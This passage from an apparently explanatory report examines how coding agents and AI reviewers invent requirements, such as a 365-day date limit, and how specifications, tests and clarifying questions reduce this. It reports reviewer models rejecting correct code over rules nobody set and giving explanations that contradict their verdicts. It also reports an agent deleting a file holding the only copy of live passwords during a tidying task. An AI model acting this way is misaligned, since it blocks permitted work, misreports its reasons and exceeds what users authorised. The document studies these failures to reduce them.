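The tests in the table each check one exact result. A property test checks a statement that must hold for many inputs, so the tester doesn't need to work out every result by hand. The request supports three such properties:

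- An earlier date never returns fewer orders than a later one.
- Every order in the list was placed on or after the given date.
- The date of the shop's oldest order gives the same orders as `orders list` without the option.

The first property follows from the request. If date *a* is earlier than date *b*, any order placed on or after *b* was also placed after *a*, so the list for *a* must include every order in the list for *b*. A program tests this by generating pairs of dates and comparing the two lists. Suppose `--since` returns 240 orders for a date 300 days ago. For a date 400 days ago, the agent's patch prints an error and no orders, which breaks the property.

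One property is rarely enough. A program that ignored the option and printed every order would satisfy the first and third properties but break the second. A program that never printed anything would satisfy the first two but break the third. The third property also exposes the patch that filters `active_orders`, provided the shop has at least one cancelled order. None of the three exposes the extra formats or the filter class.

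The inputs matter as much as the properties. If the test program picks dates only from the past month, it will never reach the 365-day limit, however many pairs it tries. Each property also needs a source, such as the owner's request. The owner never asked for the list to show the newest orders first, so a test that assumes this natural-sounding rule could reject the correct patch.

### Linking predicted behaviours to clauses

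*BeSpec* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that has a model rewrite a programming problem as numbered clauses and predict how a correct program should behave. Each prediction is a small program that checks either a single answer or a relation between two answers, and is linked to the clause that supports it. The system then generates up to 20 independent solutions, runs them on new inputs and looks for any that break a prediction.

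A broken prediction can mean that the solution is wrong, the prediction is wrong, or a clause is unclear. BeSpec first checks whether the original problem requires the predicted behaviour. It relies on the problem's published examples where they settle the question, then on agreement among solutions that pass those examples, and then on the judgment of a model given only the original problem and the competing behaviours. If a clause is at fault, BeSpec rewrites it and generates new solutions from the revised clause.

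In one problem, a player may erase a number from a list if it isn't divisible by its position plus one, and the program must decide whether the player can erase the whole list. For the list [1, 3], the player can erase the 1, because it isn't divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves up to position 1, the player can erase it too, and the answer is yes. If it stays in position 2, the player can't erase it, because it is divisible by 3, and the answer is no. The problem statement doesn't say whether the remaining numbers move up, so different solutions can follow different rules. BeSpec traces the disagreement to this omission and adds a clause saying that they do.

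Xu and colleagues tested BeSpec on competitive programming problems and compared it with nine other methods. With gpt-5-mini, it solved an average of 70.6% of the problems across six sets of hidden tests, against 64.6% for the best other method. The gains were larger with two smaller open-weight models, from 35.6% to 44.0% for qwen3-coder-30b and from 34.8% to 41.3% for glm-4.7-flash. These results show that BeSpec produces more correct programs, but they don't measure how many invented rules it removes.

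An audit of 40 problems per model comes closer to answering that question. The auditors looked at predicted behaviours that BeSpec had accepted as required. Of those they could check, 0 of 88 were wrong for gpt-5-mini, 23 of 104 for glm-4.7-flash and 8 of 83 for qwen3-coder-30b. A link to a clause therefore doesn't guarantee that the clause supports the behaviour.

BeSpec improved the specification in 55 of the 120 audited runs and damaged it in 12. Only one of those 12 involved a predicted behaviour that the auditors found to be false. In the other 11, the system added a false rule or removed a correct one while diagnosing the problem or rewriting the clauses. An invented requirement that enters a specification this way is especially hard to find, because every later test can be based on it.

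The audit also found ten runs in which all the solutions shared a misreading. In each run, a published example exposed the mistake. An owner can guard against such mistakes in the same way by adding one worked example to the request, such as an order from two years ago that `--since` should list.

### Broad checks and invented checks

A model can write many more tests than a person would, and some of them will cover cases that the person forgot. But tests that go further beyond the given examples may also enforce rules that the request doesn't support. *When Verification Explores Too Far* reports a small pilot study of this problem. A model wrote checks from a software requirement and a description of the program's public functions, without seeing the code. The researchers varied how much of the public examples they showed the model and how closely it had to follow them. They used a known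 correct program to judge whether each check was valid.

These are the results for one case:

| Instructions to the model | Valid checks | Useful kinds of behaviour covered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 2 |
| Strongest encouragement to explore | 30% | 9 |

Five of the nine kinds of behaviour appeared only in the broad checks. But seven out of ten of these checks were invalid, so a team that rejected every patch that failed one would often reject correct code. Structured instructions produced only valid checks, but they all covered a single kind of behaviour.

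The pilot covers only two families of bugs, and these percentages come from a single case, so they could be quite different for other programs. Judging the checks was also difficult. A second round of labelling matched the first on about 81% of a sample, and the researchers could not confirm that the labellers had worked independently. An invalid check may also contain an ordinary mistake rather than an invented rule. The pilot shows that the number of behaviours covered can be a misleading measure of quality, but it can't show how often models invent checks in practice.

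The shop would benefit most from a broad set of checks by using them as a list of questions. If one check requires `--since` to reject future dates, the reviewer can look for a clause or another command that supports the rule. If there is none, the reviewer can ask the owner, who may want the error because a future date is usually a typo. Until the owner answers, the check should not block the three-line patch, which accepts a future date and prints an empty list.

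## When the reviewer is a language model

A model reviewing the three-line `--since` patch may reject it for not limiting how old a date can be. The shop would then face the 365-day rule again, this time in a review comment. Models already review many patches, and *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents supersede human inspection. A model's error rate as a reviewer matters more when fewer people check its verdicts.

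### Correct code that models rejected

Jin and Chen (2026) measured this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* with just over 700 short Python tasks. The tasks come from HumanEval, MBPP and from QuixBugs, which is a small set of algorithms with known bugs. Each task has a correct solution and a faulty one. Five models read the task description with one solution at a time and judged, without running the code, whether it met the requirement.

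The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for a brief explanation. The longest told the model that if its answer was no, it should explain why and then fix the code. These are the results on HumanEval:

| Model | False rejection, verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
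| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

With the longest prompt, GPT-4o rejected 120 of the 164 correct programs, up from 43. On MBPP, its false rejection rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%. False acceptances were usually less common, but Mistral Small accepted 40% of the faulty QuixBugs programs when asked only for a verdict.

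Every model rejected more correct code with the longest prompt than with the shortest, on all three benchmarks. Both longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have caused the rejections. Perhaps the models rejected more code because a request for a fix implies that something is broken.

The exact rates are less reliable than the direction. An earlier paper, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), reports that GPT-4o wrongly rejected 47.6% of the HumanEval solutions with the verdict-only prompt, nearly twice the later figure. Some rejections may also be defensible, because a vague task can have several reasonable readings and the reference solution may follow only one.

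### The reasons the models gave

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 false rejections from the two longer prompts by the main reason in the explanation. The last column of this table shows how each reason might look in a review of the three-line patch:

| Main reason | False rejections | Share | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 2,018 | 48.2% | The filter is wrong, with no date given for which it fails |
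| Added requirement | 589 | 14.1% | The option must refuse dates more than a year old |
| Boundary error | 553 | 13.2% | `>=` leaves out orders placed on the date itself |
| Misread specification | 492 | 11.7% | The owner wanted orders from before the date |
| Eight other reasons | 538 | 12.8% | The list will be too slow for a large shop |

An "added requirement" is an invented requirement. Some of the eight other reasons are similar, such as treating speed as mandatory or assuming stricter input types than the task states. But even if all 538 counted, invented requirements would explain only 27% of the false rejections. More often, the models were wrong about what the code does or what the task says. The share could be higher than 27% if some of the vague "logic errors" are based on an unstated rule.

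Roughly 8% of all verdicts on correct programs with these two prompts resulted from added requirements. This is one of the few direct estimates of how often models invent requirements, though it covers reviewing code rather than writing it. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced 217 of the 589 cases.

A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict. GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict in 61 responses, and in 93% of those it rejected code that its explanation described as correct. Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to quote the clause that the code breaks and give an input on which the code fails. A reviewer that rejected code for lacking a one-year limit would find no clause to quote in the shop owner's request.

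### How often a rejection is wrong

Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviews 100 patches with the longest prompt, and 80 of them are correct. At its HumanEval rates, it rejects 36% of the correct patches, or about 29. It also rejects nearly all of the 20 faulty ones, since it accepts only 0.61% of faulty patches. About 29 of its 49 rejections are wrong, but nearly all of the 51 patches it accepts are correct.

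In general, if *c* is the share of patches that are correct, *r* the false-rejection rate and *a* the false-acceptance rate, the share of rejections that are wrong is

*cr* / (*cr* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)).

For the same reviewer, this gives:

| Correct patches out of 100 | Rejections | Wrong rejections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68 | 18 | 27% |
| 80 | 49 | 29 | 59% |
| 95 | 39 | 34 | 87% |

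As coding agents improve, a larger share of rejections will be wrong unless the reviewers improve too.

With the verdict-only prompt, the model would wrongly reject about 21 of the 80 correct patches, compared with 29 with the longest prompt. It would accept about 0.5 faulty patches, compared with 0.1. The longest prompt therefore produces roughly 21 extra wrong rejections for each additional faulty patch it catches. That ratio is very uncertain because the model accepted only four of the 164 faulty programs with the verdict-only prompt and one with the longest. A team whose mistakes could injure people might still prefer the longest prompt.

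### Running the proposed fix

Jin and Chen also tested a filter that uses the model's own fix to check its rejection. The filter runs the original program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the task description:

| Original program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs | Accepts the original, because the fix was unnecessary |
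| Passes | Fails | Accepts the original, because the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Drops the extra tests and asks the model again, up to twice |

Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose by at most 2.5 percentage points. In the example with 80 correct patches, about 7 of 26 rejections would be wrong at Claude Sonnet 4.5's filtered rates on HumanEval.

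The filter needs code it can run and tests that cover the disputed behaviour. The benchmarks supply tests that correct solutions should pass, which explains much of the improvement. A team with equally good tests could run them without using a model.

In the shop example, the filter's result would depend on the dates in the tests. Suppose the reviewer rejects the three-line patch and proposes a version with the 365-day limit. If a test requests orders from 400 days ago, the patch passes and the reviewer's version fails, so the filter correctly accepts the patch. But if GPT-4o has written a test that enforces the limit, the results are reversed and the filter keeps the wrong rejection. The filter can also undo a correct rejection. If the reviewer rejects the agent's patch and removes its limit, but every test uses a recent date, both versions pass and the filter restores the limit.

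Changing the prompt requires no tests. In a 2025 study, Jin and Chen tried two prompts that don't ask for a fix. In one, the model lists what the task requires and then checks the code against each item. In the other, it describes the required behaviour and the code's behaviour separately, then compares them. On HumanEval, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of correct programs with a prompt that asked only for a verdict, 72.0% with the list and 85.4% with the comparison. Results elsewhere were mixed, and on MBPP the list lowered GPT-4o's share from 63.7% to 48.3%. The study reports only how the models judged correct code, a measure on which a model that accepted every program would score 100%, so these prompts may also have made the models accept more faulty programs.

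### Contradictory requirements at a carmaker

If the written requirements contradict each other, a reviewer that picks one reading will reject code that follows the other. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) describes a system at the carmaker NIO that records such problems instead of settling them. It uses two agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The first turns the requirements into checkable rules and puts contradictory, ambiguous or untestable text on a separate list. The second compares the code with the rules.

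One requirement for in-vehicle WiFi was that passwords contain uppercase letters, lowercase letters, digits and special characters, but the example beside it broke that rule. The first agent flagged the contradiction, which nobody had noticed for more than a year.

In the wider analysis, the agent found 75 issues in 222 items. Zhou and colleagues checked the rules for the WiFi system by hand and found none wrong. The second agent reported eight failures or unknowns in the WiFi code. One was a serious bug, which the developers then fixed. The team found no false alarms among the findings it inspected, although missing records left a few in dispute. These results are encouraging but preliminary, because the team did not measure how many rules or faults the agents missed.

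The separation between rules and issues isn't complete. One requirement was that the hotspot should switch off when the system was "not in use", but the phrase wasn't defined. The first agent marked the resulting rule as low-confidence, but the second still reported a high-confidence mismatch because the code checked only for local inactivity. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a defect in the requirement, not the code. A team that acted on the report alone might have changed the code to fit the agent's reading.

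### Newer models that can run the code

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, found the opposite balance of errors in newer models. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for the web framework Django. All 90 had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, but 55 were classed as wrong after stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

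Each model reviewed patches at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. Depending on the model and setting, the reviewers rejected 6% to 20% of the correct patches and accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong ones. Opus 5.5 rejected two of the 35 correct patches at every setting, while higher effort reduced the number of wrong patches it accepted from 37 to 25. At its high-effort rates, it would reject about 5 of the 80 correct patches in the earlier example and accept 9 of the 20 faulty ones.

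Newer models are only one possible reason for the difference. These reviewers could run the code, and 216 of their 232 rejections included a failing input or a command and its result. Their prompt allowed a rejection only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. The wrong patches were also unusually hard to catch because they had already passed a set of tests.

The reviewers rejected a correct patch 27 times in all. In 15 of these reviews, they demanded more than the task required. One review described a defect that doesn't occur, while 18 described a real defect that is also in the developers' fix. The newer models therefore usually described the code's behavior correctly, but were often wrong about whether anyone had asked for it to behave differently. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, two of the models under test, assigned these categories, and no person checked them. Shen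 also develops a tool that uses this kind of review.

The high rate of false acceptance may be overstated. A model judged that for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task didn't require the behaviour that the failing test checked. If that judgement is correct, the stricter tests may have enforced invented requirements, and some of the acceptances were right. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the reviewer described the defect that the test checked for but still accepted the patch.

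### Reviewers in real projects

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, examined 31,073 developer replies to comments by CodeRabbit, an AI reviewer, in 239 open-source projects up to September 2025. Developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%, and the rest led to further discussion. Of the rejected comments, 43.3% described a problem that didn't exist, 23.7% objected to something the developer had done deliberately, and 10.0% went beyond the purpose of the change.

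In one case, CodeRabbit suggested adding error handling to a function that fetched data from a server. Its proposed code logged the error and then raised it again. The developer answered, "No error handling intended during this prototype phase." The suggestion might have been right for a finished product, but the developer, who set the requirements, had decided against it.

The rejection rate applies only to comments that received a reply, which were fewer than a tenth of those CodeRabbit made in these projects. Developers may have fixed other problems without replying, or ignored poor suggestions. The acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month.

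### When the coding agent obeys the reviewer

A coding agent has less reason than that developer to refuse. It may treat the review as an instruction, and it usually can't ask the owner. The 365-day limit could then enter the program in four steps:

1. The agent submits the three-line patch.
2. The reviewer rejects it because it accepts very old dates.
3. The agent adds the limit and a test for it.
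4. The reviewer finds its demand met and accepts the patch.

Someone who later looks for the source of the limit will find a review comment in which the reviewer asked for it. Like the approved Greenhouse ticket, the comment makes an invented requirement look like a genuine request.

A high false-rejection rate could trigger this loop often. If a reviewer wrongly rejects a correct patch with probability *r* on each review, the patch will be rejected *r*/(1 − *r*) times on average before it passes. That is 0.06 for Opus 5.5 at high effort, 0.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the longest prompt and 2.7 for GPT-4o. This assumes that the patch stays correct and the verdicts are independent. The real numbers could be lower, because a reviewer may accept the patch once the agent has added what the reviewer asked for, but the addition would remain in the code.

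Nobody appears to have measured how often this loop adds invented requirements. The closest field data come from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, which includes 928 conversations in which an agent reviewed agent-written code, usually its own. Related code changes followed in 30.9% of them, so agents don't act on every comment. The study doesn't record whether the reviewers' requests had a source.

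It also compares suggestions that projects adopted, mostly for code written by people. An AI reviewer's suggestion added 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09 for a human's. Complexity rose slightly after the AI suggestions and fell slightly after the human ones. These differences are small, and suggestions from one AI reviewer, Greptile, reduced complexity.

In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) built a loop in which a reviewer comments on the code, a critic challenges the review, and the coding agent revises until the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there is nothing to fix. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every role, the loop raised the share of solved programming problems from 77% to 87%, so a team that removed review altogether could lose real improvements.

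When Qiu and Gill tested the reviews on their own, the critic sometimes added to the problem. In one case, it endorsed all of the reviewer's tentative concerns and added a speculative bug. The model that graded the review judged three of its five comments to be fabricated. Requiring the reviewer and critic to support disputed points with code raised their score for matching human reviewers' comments from 0.457 to 0.533. A single reviewer scored 0.495. But quoted code shows only what the program does, so a reviewer would still have to quote the owner to justify a limit on dates. The experiments measured solved problems and matching comments, not how much code the loop added.

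### Asking only for needless code

A reviewer can also be told to look only for code to remove. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) came close to testing this by asking 17 models to justify every block of their own working patches and drop any they couldn't justify. To decide which blocks were needed, the researchers reverted each one, reran the hidden tests and compared the block's effect on behaviour with that of the developers' patch.

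Of the dropped code blocks, 65.7% were unneeded, compared with roughly one in six blocks overall, so the models did far better than chance. Removing the dropped blocks broke 1.8% of the patches. But the models found only 35.5% of the unneeded blocks. A model can apparently justify most of its needless code when asked, which is a good reason to ask for a source and not just a justification.

Goel and colleagues compared this with a program that removed every block it could delete without making the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests fail. It found 67.3% of the unneeded blocks, but fewer than half of its removals were correct, and about 11% of the patches stopped working. Most of the wrongly removed code supported behaviour that none of those tests checked.

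Training a model to shorten patches may work better than just asking one to do it. The model that Luo and colleagues trained for this task lost far fewer solved tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had no special training. Their model learned from concise human patches that another model had inflated with needless helpers, unrelated edits and overly complex fixes. Neither experiment tested whether a model can recognize an invented requirement that changes what users can do.

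## What clearer specifications, questions and instructions prevent

Review and testing deal with additions after an agent makes them. A team can also try to prevent additions by writing a fuller specification, letting the agent ask questions, or giving it standing instructions about how much to do.

### Writing the rules down before prompting

In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) had 72 people with training in requirements engineering write a small Python program with ChatGPT-4o. Half built a function that suggests free meeting times, and the other half built one that checks whether a set of requests fits the available resources. The task descriptions left many details unspecified. For instance, the meeting function had to respect "typical working hours", which the description didn't define.

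A third of the participants could start prompting immediately. Another third first filled in a light template with fields for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template that also asked for invariants (properties that must always hold), negative requirements (things the program must not do), edge cases and rules for breaking ties. Each program then faced 33 hidden tests, some of which targeted unsupported assumptions:

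| Specification | Average failed tests | Failure rate on tests for unsupported assumptions | Participants' estimate of their own pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.54 | 58.3% | 22.8 points too high |
| Light template | 19.67 | 49.5% | 5.7 points too high |
| Longer template | 11.38 | 23.6% | 22.2 points too low |

The light template reduced failures by 8.7% and the longer one by 47.2%. In a simple comparison of the groups, chance is unlikely to explain the difference. A second analysis, which adjusts for the task, also estimates that the longer template roughly halved failures, but this estimate is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Even with the longer template, only one of the 24 programs passed every test.

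The hidden tests make the result harder to interpret. Onagh and Nayebi based them partly on the task descriptions and partly on "plausible domain rules" that the participants never saw. Participants had to guess when the working day began, for example. The longer template probably made them think of more such rules, so more of their guesses matched the tests. If they had been writing the program for someone else, those guesses could have been invented requirements. The experiment is therefore better evidence that explicit rules improve the code than that they stop a model from inventing others.

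It also can't show which part of the longer template helped most. Programs did better when the specification included invariants or negative requirements, but only the longer template has fields for these. Programs did worse when the specification included acceptance criteria, perhaps because the published version of the longer template has no field for them.

Participants without a specification expected to pass about 57% of the tests but passed 35%. Those with the longer template expected about 43% but passed 66%. Onagh and Nayebi describe this as better calibration, but the second group underestimated its results by about as much as the first overestimated. Underestimating the code is safer if it leads people to check more carefully, though it can also waste their time.

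The participants then had to add a new requirement, such as a ban on Friday meetings that start after 15:00. In eight of the 72 programs, this broke at least one test that had passed before. Four of the eight came from the longer-template group and two from each of the other groups. The paper's averages imply that about one test broke per affected program with the longer template or no specification, and 4.5 with the light template. Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit specifications make such breakages less severe, but this is true only compared with the two affected programs in the light-template group.

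### One exclusion for the `--since` option

The shop owner could add a negative requirement to the request in one sentence:

> Add a `--since DATE` option to `orders list` that lists orders placed on or after the date. Do not reject a date because it is old.

The original request conflicted with the 365-day limit only by implication. With the sentence in place, the agent would have to break an explicit instruction to add the limit. A tester can also cite the sentence to justify the 400-day test, and a reviewer can use it to reject the limit without asking the owner.

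The new sentence does not exclude the extra date formats or the filter class. The owner could add them, but only after thinking of them, and a list of everything the patch should not do would soon be longer than the patch. A positive rule can cover more cases. For example, "Accept every valid date" rules out the 365-day limit and also a ban on future dates, which the owner may not have considered.

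Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to its Claude models, recommends telling the model what to do instead of what not to do, and explaining the reason for an instruction. Its examples concern the format of text, so they are not evidence about business rules, but a reason could help here. If the owner writes that staff use the option to answer questions about past refunds, the agent has grounds to accept old dates and include cancelled orders.

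An exclusion is most useful against a mistake that, like the age limit, could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Specifications drafted by a model

A model can fill in a long, tedious template in seconds, but it may add its own rules. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, had GPT-5.4-mini write requirements for two existing programs, a student project for hiring drivers and the desktop version of the messaging application Mattermost. The model presented 114 requirements as implemented, but human evaluators judged that seven of them (6.1%) were not. Six of the seven came from the student project.

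The evaluators relied on code excerpts that another agent had selected, so they may have misjudged a requirement if the agent missed the relevant lines. The model was also describing existing software. Drafting requirements for a new feature leaves it more room to invent, so the rate could be quite different.

The 6.1% also leaves out invented rules that are already in the code. The evaluators would have counted the 365-day limit as implemented, so the rules in a specification written from code need to be checked for a source, just like the rules in the code itself.

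Wording can make invented requirements harder to spot. Korn and colleagues found wording problems in 24.5% of the requirements that were supposed to have none. The most common problem was combining several behaviours in one requirement. Someone approving "the option accepts a date within the past year and rejects invalid input" might think only about the second half. Splitting it into two requirements forces the owner to approve the one-year limit separately.

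### Letting the agent ask

Whoever writes a specification has to anticipate what the agent will need to know, whereas an agent that can ask questions can identify the gaps itself. *SWE-Clar* tests this with 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent receives an incomplete request and questions a simulated client, a second model that has the complete requirements. The coding agent decides when to stop asking, then builds the software without further help. A task counts as solved only if the software passes every acceptance test.

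The researchers compared four conditions for two of the smaller models:

| Information available to the coding agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request and files only | 6% | 5% |
| Questions allowed while coding | 26% | 13% |
| Questions allowed only before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions before coding closed more than half the gap in results between the incomplete request and the complete requirements. But the 6% and 5% don't measure how often the models invented rules. The initial request may leave out how the tests will run the program or what output they expect, so an agent can fail without inventing any rules. Even with complete requirements, the two models failed more than a quarter of the tasks on average, so better information cannot prevent every failure.

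Agents did worse when they could keep asking questions during the work, which seems odd. The researchers suggest that an agent may confuse its old assumptions with the client's later answers. This explanation fits the earlier experiments in which models struggled to recover from a premature solution, but the comparison doesn't test it directly.

The agents also stopped asking questions too early. Across nine models, they had full details of only about 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, on average, when they began coding. Even when an agent got a full answer, it didn't always use it. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that invalid historical data should produce an error, but its program converted an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list, so no error occurred.

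The client's answers can also be wrong. A supervising model checked the simulated client's replies before the coding agent saw them. It requested changes to the replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, and just over half of those replies had been wrong. A shop owner who answers from memory has no such check. A mistaken answer can be especially hard to correct later because a reviewer will accept it as the source of the rule.

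### Knowing when something is missing

Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, tested the use of clarifying questions in work on existing programs, using a version of SWE-bench Verified with details missing from the task descriptions. They separated the search for missing information from the coding, so the agent writing a patch did not also have to decide whether it knew enough. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this system solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

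Edwards and Schuster call this well-calibrated uncertainty, but *CONTRA* (2026) reports that their method often misses necessary questions. *CONTRA* introduces a method that collects many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, it had the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones, on agents built with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because *CONTRA* used programming problems instead of existing projects, and a method can ask more questions on harder tasks and still miss many that matter.

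The benchmarks score solved tasks or the agent's choice of questions, but they don't count invented rules. An agent that adds a 365-day limit may never have seen the date range as an open question, in which case permission to ask would not have helped. If it had asked "How far back should the option go?", the owner could have answered, but the question might have suggested that some limit was necessary. Questions are best for choices that the program has to make, since the agent can leave out an optional restriction without asking.

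### When a question is worth the interruption

A question costs the owner time and may leave the agent waiting. Suppose a guess has a probability *q* of being wrong, a wrong guess costs *W* minutes to find and fix, and an interruption costs *c* minutes. Asking is worthwhile if

*qW* > *c*.

With constructed figures and an interruption that costs five minutes, the shop's agent might weigh its choices like this:

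| Open choice | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to list cancelled orders | 40% | 60 minutes | 24 minutes | Ask |
| Which date format to read | 20% | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | Use the one the program prints, and say so |
| How to name a variable | 1% | 5 minutes | 0.05 minutes | Follow the surrounding code |

This assumes that somebody will notice the wrong guess. If nobody notices for a year, *W* could be much larger. It also assumes that the answer will be right and that the agent can estimate its own uncertainty, which is doubtful given the missed questions.

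A model interrupts the user less often when it puts several questions in one message. In Li, Wu and Chang's *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of deliberately vague programming problems, GPT5-Coder took an average of 1.5 turns to resolve a missing detail, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. The scripted user replies immediately, so the benchmark measures the length of a conversation but not the hours a real agent might wait for a business owner who is busy serving customers.

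Too many questions can be as annoying as a wrong guess. A writer on The Product Compass complains that Claude Opus 5 asked whether to follow a naming convention visible in the folder it had just read, and that it ended five pieces of work in one session by offering to update the documentation. The writer's solution is to tell the model to act first and report afterwards when a step takes little effort and is easy to reverse. This is one person's experience, and such a rule needs a limit on scope, or the model might update the documentation without being asked.

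The results from *SWE-Clar* support asking questions early, as do the real conversations behind its tasks. On average, 69% of the requirements that clients revealed after their initial request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. However, Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* notes that some gaps become visible only once the work has begun, and recommends looking for unknowns before, during and after implementation. The comparison of early and continued questions tested only two smaller models, so stronger ones may be better at combining late answers with existing code.

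### Instructions against overengineering

Developers can also give the model general instructions that apply to every task. *Prompting best practices* warns that Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tend to overengineer by creating extra files, adding unnecessary abstractions and building in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic suggests a prompt with rules for four kinds of additions:

| Kind of addition | What the suggested wording asks for | Effect on the shop's patch |
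|---|---|---|
| Scope | No features, refactoring or improvements beyond the request | Rules out the extra date formats, unless the agent considers them necessary |
| Documentation | No comments or type annotations on unchanged code | Little effect |
| Defensive code | No checks or fallbacks for situations that cannot happen | May leave the 365-day limit in place |
| Abstractions | No helpers or general structures for a single use | Rules out the filter class |

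Wording like the rule on defensive code can't replace a specification. The rule allows validation of user input, which includes a date typed by a clerk, so an agent could see the 365-day limit as permitted validation. The agent might also remove the second manager check on refunds, because the rule requires it to trust internal code.

Anthropic publishes no figures on how well this wording works. The best evidence for such instructions comes from the experiments in which a clause about preserving the original code reduced over-editing and an "anti-slop" prompt made programs less verbose, but those experiments used different wording and mostly different models. Anthropic advises developers to assume that a technique that names a model was measured on that model, and to test it before using it on another.

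The warning about abstractions names only the two older models, but Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that this later model may add unrequested steps or apply its own judgement about what the task should be. For narrow tasks, it recommends an explicit limit that begins "Deliver what was asked, at the scope intended." The suggested wording also tells the model to make routine decisions itself, so it addresses needless questions as well as additions.

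*Prompting best practices* also offers a prompt that can encourage additions, meant for developers who want Claude to take more initiative. It tells the model to infer the most useful likely action and proceed when the user's intent is unclear. It also tells the model to look up missing details instead of guessing, but the owner's intentions may not be in any file. A team that combines this prompt with the warning against overengineering should decide which takes priority.

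### Stating what the agent may touch

Coding agents can also go beyond a request through their actions, such as deleting a file or reading a password. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 500 harmless tasks in which an agent might do this. In one task, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but one is an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five files.

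To test the effect of stating the scope, Qu and colleagues used a separate set of 76 tasks. Each had two versions that were identical except for a block of text defining what the user had authorized. These are the shares of Claude Code runs with at least one unauthorized action:

| Model in Claude Code | With the statement of scope | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |
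| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |

The statement clearly helped on these tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 tasks by hand. A repeat with MiniMax-M2.7 gave a rate of 6.6% without the statement, far below the 21.1% in the table. In the set of 500, which also varied the wording, files and distractions, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

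The program around the model mattered more than the choice of model. On the 500 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took unauthorized actions in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, a coding agent that asks whether to continue. OpenHands did not complete fewer tasks overall, although its figures exclude runs that timed out. This suggests that requiring the model to get permission can work better than instructing it to be careful.

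The results don't apply directly to needless code. The benchmark counts actions that a program can detect, such as the deletion of a particular file. An agent could add the 365-day limit and the filter class without triggering any of the benchmark's checks, because the owner has authorized it to edit the files involved. A statement such as "change only the files for the order list" would prevent edits to other files, but it wouldn't prevent either addition.

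### Removing most of the system prompt

Adding more instructions beyond a statement of scope may not help. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Thariq Shihipar, Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request, for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic found "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations".

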